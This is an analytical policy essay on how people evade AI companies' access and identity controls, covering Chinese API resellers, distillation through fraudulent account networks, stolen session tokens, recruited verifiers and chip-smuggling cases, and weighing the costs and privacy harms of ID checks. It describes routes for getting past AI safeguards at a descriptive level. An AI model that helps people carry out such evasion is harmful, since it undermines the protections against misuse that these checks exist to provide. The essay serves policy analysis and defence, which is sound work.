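Anthropic reports that the labs got their access through commercial proxy services. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot.

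Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks Anthropic and the White House are wrong to treat the market for resold AI access as something a few labs designed for themselves. The resellers, known in China as transfer stations, advertise openly and serve professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want better models than they can get at home. A customer sends requests to the reseller, which forwards them through an account it controls and passes back the answers. Customers pay in Chinese currency, often about a tenth of the official price.

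Few resellers do everything themselves. Qian describes separate suppliers of accounts, phone numbers and payment cards, resellers who keep the accounts running, and smaller shops further down the chain that buy access wholesale. If an AI company shuts down one reseller, the reseller's suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can open within hours.

The prices are so low partly because the accounts cost the resellers little. They collect free credits, exploit discounts and split flat-rate subscriptions among several people. Some accounts were paid for with stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Resellers may also supply a cheaper model than the one they advertise, or keep customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Chinese developers described the sale of conversations, but Qian found no proof of how widespread it is.

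In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured part of the market. They first examined the code behind papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 had used at least one unofficial service. They then traced the same services through other public code and found 17 of them in 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where AI companies restrict access. The counts include only users who published their code, so they show that the practice is common among researchers but do not measure the size of the market.

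The resellers are themselves hard to identify. Individuals who disclose no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services, and only one service has a valid company registration. Four of the services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether three of the services supplied the models they sold. They put a fixed set of questions to 24 endpoints, each sold as a particular model, and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one sold, and three more differed substantially from the official version. The method was correct 96% of the time in a trial where the researchers already knew which model was responding. The models sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on a medical exam, while the real model scored 83.82%.

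Some people who think they have evaded a restriction have bought access to a model that isn't restricted. A reseller's customer count therefore overstates how many people reach the restricted model. A lab that buys conversations from a reseller may also train on the outputs of a much weaker model.

### Real people who pass the check for someone else

When an AI company demands ID, resellers can use generated documents and faces to get past remote checks, according to Qian. In a method that takes more work, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the verification themselves. Qian bases this on informal conversations and desk research, and gives no figure for how many accounts come from recruitment.

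Recruiting people to use their faces to verify AI accounts resembles the trade in World ID credentials, in which sellers offered the iris scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. Qian warns that somebody who has collected a person's face for an AI account can use it again to open a fraudulent bank account, leaving that person to deal with the police and the debts.

Resale creates a bigger problem for identity checks than the recruiting does. Even if every account a reseller controls belonged to a real, correctly identified person, Anthropic would still not know who the customers sending requests through those accounts are. It sees the reseller's network address instead of theirs, and if it bans one account, the customers move to another. Qian argues that a terrorist could hide behind a reseller just as a student does.

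That is a fair warning about tracing and banning people, but a reseller doesn't remove Anthropic's other safeguards. Requests still go through the classifiers that look for help with weapons. The models that the agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot were available to the public, not reserved for vetted users. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* mentions that Anthropic was investigating claims of unauthorised access to the restricted Mythos model, but doesn't describe the method. There is much less public evidence about evasion of the verified tiers than about evasion involving ordinary accounts.

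Many users can get around the restrictions without a reseller, a recruit or a forged face. Qian says in an acknowledgement that she uses Claude from mainland China over a VPN and has not triggered an ID check.

### Stolen logins and free trials

Other evaders use accounts that honest customers have already opened. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had not authorised, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. Thieves resell such access at a discount.

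Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security and so benefits from concern about the problem, but he gives some checkable detail. Okta examined one collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who has one doesn't need the password or the code sent to the owner's phone.

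An identity check at sign-up can't prevent somebody from misusing a model through a stolen account, and it may mislead investigators because the name on file is the victim's.

Kirk also describes mass sign-ups for free trials. In one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to register with one AI video company from 251 network addresses, an average of about 418 each. The attackers often used disposable email addresses. This is the clearest example of invented people in an AI service, but each one required only an email address. Even a simple ID check would have made the attack far more expensive.

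Startup credits are a more valuable target. According to Kirk, Anthropic offers startups up to $100,000 in free credits and Google up to $350,000. That may help explain why startup accounts were among the routes distillers exploited most, though Anthropic doesn't mention the credits.

### Front companies and foreign data centres

People have evaded chip controls using companies and paperwork. A US indictment unsealed in Florida in November 2025 accuses four people of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a company that, despite its name, never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors say 400 A100 chips reached China and that agents stopped two later shipments.

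In Texas, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In a related case, prosecutors allege that intermediaries told sellers the chips were for customers in the US or third countries, and that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, a forgery that would have required only a label printer.

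A New York indictment from March 2026 accuses three people linked to the server maker Super Micro of selling servers through a company in South-East Asia that passed many of them on to China. The conspirators allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count. It is harder to deceive an inspector in person than over a webcam, but people will go to great lengths to do it when the goods are worth billions of dollars.

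Unlike the people in these cases, who bought and moved chips, customers who rent chips have often had no need to deceive anyone. Chinese tender documents made public in 2024 show that Shenzhen University paid about $28,000 through an intermediary for an Amazon cloud account to use A100 and H100 chips. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought the chips with INF Tech already lined up as the customer. The arrangement appears to have been legal. The cluster would have nearly seven times the capacity at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence.

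Until September 2025, Chinese-owned companies abroad could use Claude openly. Anthropic then barred any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. To enforce the rule, Anthropic has to know who owns its customers.

### Which part of the identity control failed?

The cases can be sorted by the five ways an identity control fails, although several fit only loosely and some can't be placed:

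| Case | What the evaders did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba | Used about 49,000 "fraudulent" accounts, many through resellers | Not revealed |
| StepFun | Shared a pool of employees' accounts | Probably handed-over accounts |
| Resellers who recruit people | Had real people complete the check | Handed-over accounts |
| Resellers who use stolen cards | Paid in somebody else's name | Stolen payment details; identity not revealed |
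| Free-trial sign-ups | Registered in bulk with disposable email addresses | Invented people, with no ID check to pass |
| Stolen session tokens and API keys | Took over paying customers' accounts | Hijacked accounts |
| Florida and Texas chip cases | Bought through a front company or intermediaries | Hidden buyer, similar to a hidden owner |
| New York chip case | Sold through a foreign company and staged an inspection | Hidden buyer |
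| Shenzhen University and INF Tech | Rented chips through an intermediary or abroad | None; apparently legal |
| Claimed access to Mythos | Unknown | Not revealed |

The chip cases usually involved hiding who would end up with the chips, and the owner of the company on the invoice could be genuine. A check on beneficial owners would miss the final recipient unless the seller also asked who the goods were for and followed up on the answer.

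None of these cases includes a confirmed AI or cloud account opened with a generated face or document. Qian says it can be done, and the bank frauds make that easy to believe, but Qian, Anthropic and Kirk don't describe any AI account opened this way.

Forgery may still threaten AI restrictions. Claude users have had little reason to forge a face, since Anthropic seldom asks for one. A lone forger with modest usage is also hard to notice, and might look like an ordinary customer in Anthropic's records.

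The evaders in these cases used methods that were easier than forgery. If AI companies demanded ID from everybody, accounts opened under invented names with disposable email addresses would mostly disappear, and the remaining evaders would have to forge faces, recruit real people or steal accounts. Forgery could then become much more common. But stricter face checks would have made almost no difference in the chip cases.

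### When one route closes

Evaders rarely depend on a single account or company. Anthropic found that when it banned one account in a proxy network, another took its place. The agencies describe systems that automatically switch routes when an AI company blocks a request. Moonshot allegedly drew on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

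This makes it likely that stricter checks at one company push some evaders towards others, but it doesn't show how many. A lab that already uses four suppliers may want the best features of each, and MiniMax moved because there was something new to copy, not because Anthropic had blocked it. To measure displacement, companies would have to compare traffic from the same operators before and after one of them tightened its controls.

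They could do this only by sharing data, as the agencies recommend. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other labs and cloud providers. But SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established system for exchanging intelligence on the scale the agencies want, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would run one or how the law would protect companies that took part. Action against the resellers themselves would need China's help, and according to Lawfare (2026), the US probably lacks the leverage to get it.

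When controls push evaders to another company, how much that matters depends on what they want. A lab that wants to copy the particular strengths of Claude Fable 5 gains less from a rival model, so Anthropic's controls can still set it back even if it goes elsewhere. Someone who wants help with a break-in or a weapon can use any company whose model is good enough, so their access depends on the weakest check among those companies.

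## Is a check that can be beaten still worth its costs?

A check that some people beat can still be useful if it makes abuse more expensive. An evader's cost is roughly the number of accounts needed times the price of each. By Anthropic's figures, the three Chinese labs used about 24,000 accounts for about 16 million exchanges, or about 667 per account. At an assumed price of $10 each, those accounts would cost $240,000. If a stricter check raised the price to $100, they would cost $2.4 million.

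A company can also close accounts sooner, so that the evader needs more of them:

| What the evader wants | At $10 an account | At $100 an account |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million exchanges, 667 per account | $240,000 | $2.4 million |
| 16 million exchanges, 67 per account | $2.4 million | $24 million |
| One account | $10 | $100 |

Identity checks hinder mass abuse much more than they hinder one determined attacker. If accounts cost ten times as much and are banned ten times faster, copying a model costs 100 times as much. A lab that expects to save tens of millions of dollars by copying would probably pay $2.4 million but might hesitate at $24 million. A criminal planning to extort money from a hospital won't be put off by paying $100 for an account, or by having to buy a second when the first is closed.

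The model leaves out the risk of being traced, which may matter more to a lone attacker than the price. Someone who has to show his own passport may decide against the attack. If he buys an account in another name, he avoids most of that risk but has to trust a seller who could cheat or report him. Some people won't know where to buy one. On the other hand, a reseller that pays $100 for an account and shares it among 50 customers needs only $2 from each to cover it.

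### What fake accounts cost

The best price data are for accounts that require a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account past a text-message check. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. At those prices, verifying 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200 in the US and $118,000 in Japan. The index covers social media, shopping and similar sites, so it is only a rough guide to the price of AI accounts.

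The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. But the price is lower in Russia, which also requires ID for a SIM card, than in the UK, which doesn't. Enforcement probably matters more than having a rule.

The advertised price can also understate what a buyer pays. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Without refunds, a 21% success rate means paying nearly five times the advertised price for each working account.

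Phone checks had a similar effect. In a presentation, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues said that phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as other accounts. For the accompanying study, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), they bought 4,695 verified Google accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 more. They found that criminals heavily used free internet phone services to get round the check.

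Evaders can also use one phone number for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this saves. Suppose a number costs K and can verify up to m accounts, and each account has a further cost c that the evader can't spread across accounts. Then g accounts cost g(K + c) if each has its own number, but only K⌈g/m⌉ + gc if they share numbers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

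Suppose a phone number costs $5 and verifies five accounts, and each account costs another $1. An evader who wants 100 accounts buys 20 numbers and pays $200 in total. A company that assumes one number per account would expect the evader to pay $600. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues find that this kind of estimate overstates the evader's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

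A limit on sharing fixes this without charging honest customers more, because most of them want only one account. OpenAI, for example, lets each person verify only one account or organisation. That doesn't stop the same person from verifying an account at every other AI company.

### Did registering SIM cards reduce crime?

Raising the price of fake accounts is meant to reduce abuse, but the evidence that it does is much weaker. Many governments require people to show ID before they can use a prepaid SIM card, mainly to fight terrorism and crime. The mobile operators' trade body, GSMA (2013), found no evidence that this reduces crime, and its *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) still found no empirical evidence of a direct effect. Operators have to run the registration, so they have a reason to be sceptical, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that there was no effect.

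Mexico introduced mobile phone registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, quotes the GSMA's account of an official assessment, which found that registration had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it was aimed at. In Capacity's *Concerns voiced over Mexico's biometric mobile registry*, an industry representative says the register increased crime. That is hard to establish because violence between drug cartels was escalating in the same years.

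The most favourable figure comes from the Philippines, where police recorded 42.9% less cybercrime after SIM registration took full effect, according to Manila Bulletin. The police credited the deactivation of unregistered cards. But a before-and-after comparison in one country can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes, such as how many victims reported the crime.

Later reports were less encouraging. Inquirer's *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams, says NTC* (2024) reports that the country's telecoms regulator admitted in June 2024 that text scams were continuing. GMA News' *Solon urges DICT to review SIM Registration law* cites a senator's figure of around 600,000 victims in 2024 and a caller-identification company's count of about 6.2 million reported scam texts. According to The LaSallian (2025), a student newspaper, several authorities, including the police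 cybercrime group, credited a ban on offshore gambling companies with reducing the scams.

The Philippine check was also easy to beat. An investigator disclosed that the system had accepted a photo of a monkey, according to the Inquirer's *Senators seek better safeguards from DICT as SIM scams persist*. Rappler reports that the first people arrested under the law were two men accused of selling SIM cards registered under fictitious names for 1,500 to 2,500 pesos each (roughly $27 to $45). The cards reportedly came with a link to a mobile wallet, so the price doesn't show how much registration alone added.

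The experience therefore shows the risks of badly run checks more than it shows whether good ones work. A better study would track the same measure of crime in several countries that introduced registration at different times, and compare each country with those that had not yet introduced it.

### What the banks' experience adds

Researchers have tested bank-style identity rules more carefully. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that sell this service. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity document. Many sellers were ignoring international standards that already called for such checks.

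*Drug Money and Bank Lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2020) is better evidence that rules can change behaviour. It compares Colombian towns with more and less drug trafficking before and after banks had to apply tighter controls. Deposits fell in the towns with the most trafficking, which suggests that the controls kept some drug money out of the banks. The affected banks then lent less elsewhere, and small firms that depended on them for credit invested and sold less. The study doesn't show that drug crime fell.

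Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimates that the whole anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs over 100 times as much as it recovers. The estimate is severe partly because it measures recovered money, which leaves out criminals who give up because no bank will serve them. It also covers far more than identity checks, including transaction monitoring and reporting, so it can't show what checking passports achieves.

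AI companies could avoid some of the banks' difficulties. Banks must serve almost everyone, while perhaps only a few thousand organisations need the most dangerous AI capabilities. An AI company can also see what customers do with its model, whereas a bank rarely sees what customers buy with their money.

### Counting the honest people refused

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 1% of them are fraudsters. A check catches 95% of the fraudsters and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest applicants:

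| | Applicants | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Honest applicants | 99,000 | 97,020 | 1,980 |

The check cuts the number of fraudsters who get in from 1,000 to 50, but it turns away about two honest applicants for every fraudster it stops. If only one applicant in 1,000 were a fraudster, the same check would stop 95 fraudsters and turn away 1,998 honest people, or about 21 for each fraudster.

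Whether that is acceptable depends on how much access is worth to an honest applicant and how much harm an average fraudster would do. Refusing 21 people a chatbot to prevent one free-trial scam is not justified. Refusing them may be justified if the model can attack power stations, although the 21 may include people who would have used it to repair power stations.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to publish refusal rates for their cyber programmes, so outsiders can't tell how many genuine security researchers they turn away. The companies could publish these rates for each tier, along with how many refusals they later reversed, without revealing how the checks work.

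The errors also affect some people more than others. A person whose passport has expired, whose name is spelled differently on two documents or whose country issues cards the software reads badly may fail every company's check. Some people have no acceptable document. Privacy International, a campaign group, notes that in some countries the poorest people can't register SIM cards because they lack ID, and that undocumented migrants can face the same problem. In 2022 the Nigerian government ordered operators to disconnect SIM cards that people had not linked to their national identity number, which left millions unable to make calls, according to IDS's *Why millions of Africans are right to resist mobile SIM card registration* (2022).

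People who can't register a SIM card often use one registered to someone else. In interviews for *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023), six participants in Kenya and Tanzania worried that registration could force people to do this, putting both people at greater risk. The same could happen with AI accounts. If many honest people borrowed accounts because they had no passport, an AI company would find it harder to pick out the attackers who also borrow them.

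### Passports in storage

A company that checks identity documents, or its contractor, often ends up storing them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers had got into a contractor's customer support system and might have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users. Many of these users had sent their ID to appeal a decision about their age, so a process meant to protect them from faulty checks had exposed their documents to theft.

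Three months earlier, attackers obtained about 13,000 selfies and ID photos from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they date. Tea had told users it would delete their verification pictures, but the stolen ones were still in an old storage system.

Government schemes have leaked on a far larger scale. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* records that a hacker published 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registrations, including national identity numbers and phone numbers. A customer can cancel a stolen payment card but can't easily change a face or a date of birth. Forgers can also use stolen passport images and selfies, so a leak from one company's check slightly weakens every other company's.

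Persona, which runs Anthropic's identity checks, came under scrutiny in February 2026 after security researchers found almost 2,500 files of its website code openly accessible on a server intended for US government work. The files contained software, not customers' documents, and Persona's chief executive denied that they amounted to a security flaw. Critics were more concerned about the code's features, which included comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad press about a person. Discord ended its British trial of Persona. A particular client may not use every feature in the code, so we can learn little from the finding about what happens to a Claude user's selfie, though it is a reason a user might want to know which checks a company has switched on.

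### Attaching a name to every question

Privacy groups object to identity checks even when nobody steals the data. Privacy International argues that SIM registration lets governments and companies target, profile and surveil people. Statewatch adds that a criminal can easily get someone to buy a SIM card for them, while everyone else loses the right to communicate anonymously.

These groups were writing about phones, but a similar argument applies to chatbots. People ask them about illnesses, debts, affairs, immigration problems and their employers' misconduct. If a company links those conversations to users' passports, hackers, hostile governments and anyone with a court order can identify the users much more easily. Some people will decide not to ask. Dissidents and whistleblowers may have the best reason to use an AI system anonymously and the most to lose from a leak.

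The privacy argument against checks is weaker for customers who already pay by card or sign in with a work email address, since the company or its payment firm usually has their name. It's also weaker for a security firm that applies for a restricted model to do contract work. Privacy suffers most if companies extend checks to free, general-purpose chatbots, because they would learn the names of many people who pose very little danger.

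Most participants in the Kenyan and Tanzanian interviews, however, supported SIM registration because they thought it made them safer and gave them easier access to services. Where a company doesn't need a user's name, personhood credentials could help reconcile this desire for safety and access with other people's desire for privacy.

### How far behind are open models?

Identity checks can't control who uses a model that people can download. The value of restricting a capability therefore depends on how soon a comparable open-weight model appears.

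Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best open models trailed closed ones on 3 December by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown since then because no better open model has arrived.

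The gap is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), an October study by the research group Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months before. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 165 for Claude Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models in October, but warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Even so, an open model had come close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release in April.

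*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI trusts the seven-month figure less because it ran fewer simulations than short tasks, and the simulations had no active defenders.

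The choice of test matters in other fields too. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune models for public tests, so the private results are probably closer to the real gap. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. The best way to judge an identity check is to compare open models with the restricted model it protects, which may be stronger than any model the public can use.

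Open models also have much weaker safeguards. AISI found that refusals barely hindered its tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a safety group's evaluation. Cost is not a barrier either. AISI estimates that a long attack simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it roughly matched.

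### What is a delay of several months worth?

Some critics think such a check is worth very little. The title of Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, sums up this view. Uren agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which, as he reads them, no longer believe that anyone can confine powerful cyber capabilities to well-meaning people.

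A test by Epoch AI supports him. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. No identity check at an AI company could have prevented this, because anyone can run GLM-5.3 on their own or rented hardware.

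The case for delay is that defenders can use the time, which is how AISI describes the gap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders with early access fix 20% of the remaining ones each month. That leaves 512 flaws after three months and 262 after six, so doubling the delay would roughly halve what attackers find when they get a comparable model. If defenders fix only 5% a month, 857 remain after three months and 735 after six, and the extra time helps much less. The repair rate therefore matters as much as the length of the delay.

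A gap of a few months between models may also matter more than it used to. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and more likely six. He points out that this gap is shorter than before, "but the months are denser now", because models improve more in each. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average difference of eight points between open and closed models on Epoch AI's general index. That is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

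The value of a check that only delays attackers depends largely on whether the danger comes from how capable their model is in absolute terms or relative to what defenders have. In cybersecurity, both sides keep improving, and restricting each new model can keep attackers several months behind indefinitely. With biological weapons, a model may be dangerous once it can guide somebody through a particular project, even if better models exist. When an open model reaches that level, restricting closed models no longer keeps that help from anyone. The delay before then is valuable only if people use it to prepare, for instance by making DNA suppliers screen their orders.

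A check can also do harm after its benefits have ended. A passport photo that a company collects to protect a capability for six months can still leak five years later. And if an attacker who fails the check downloads an open model instead, no company can monitor his requests or cut him off.

Governments could try to lengthen the delay by restricting open models. Mozilla, which supports open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against one. Open models also let people run AI privately, adapt it to neglected languages and study how it works.

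### How defenders of checks would reduce the costs

Supporters of identity checks can accept much of this and still want to keep them for the most dangerous capabilities. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 applicants in the earlier example needed a restricted tier, the same check would refuse about 40 honest people instead of 1,980, and the company would collect one-fiftieth as many passports. Fraudsters would probably make up a larger share of that smaller group, so the check would also stop more fraudsters for each honest person it refused.

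Checking identities only at the top tiers would do little against distillation, which used ordinary accounts, so companies would have to rely mostly on other controls to stop it.

A company can also delete the pictures after making its decision and keep only the result. This would have protected most of the people in the Tea leak, if Tea had actually done it. An independent auditor could look for forgotten copies, including those at contractors.

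A company that deletes everything can't recognise a banned person who returns or give investigators a name after an attack. As a compromise, it could keep a code computed from the document number with a secret key. The same passport would always produce the same code, but a thief without the key couldn't recover the number. The code wouldn't help if the banned person renewed the passport, and investigators would still need to get a name from somewhere else. For the highest tiers, a company might reasonably keep the name and delete the face data.

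Appeals can let in many of the honest people a check refuses. Suppose all 2,930 refused applicants in the first example appeal, and human reviewers approve 90% of the honest ones and, by mistake, 5% of the fraudsters. The number of honest people shut out falls from 1,980 to 198, while the number of fraudsters let in rises from 50 to about 98. That trade is good for an ordinary chatbot but worse for a model that can attack critical infrastructure, where reviewers would need stronger evidence, such as a passport chip.

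Reviewing 2,930 appeals at half an hour each would take 1,465 hours, or most of a year's work for one person, which a large AI company can afford. The company also has to tell applicants specifically why verification failed, so they know whether to take a better photo, renew a passport or correct a mistake in a database. Appeals should run through the same system that deletes the first set of pictures, so that nobody has to send a passport to a support desk.
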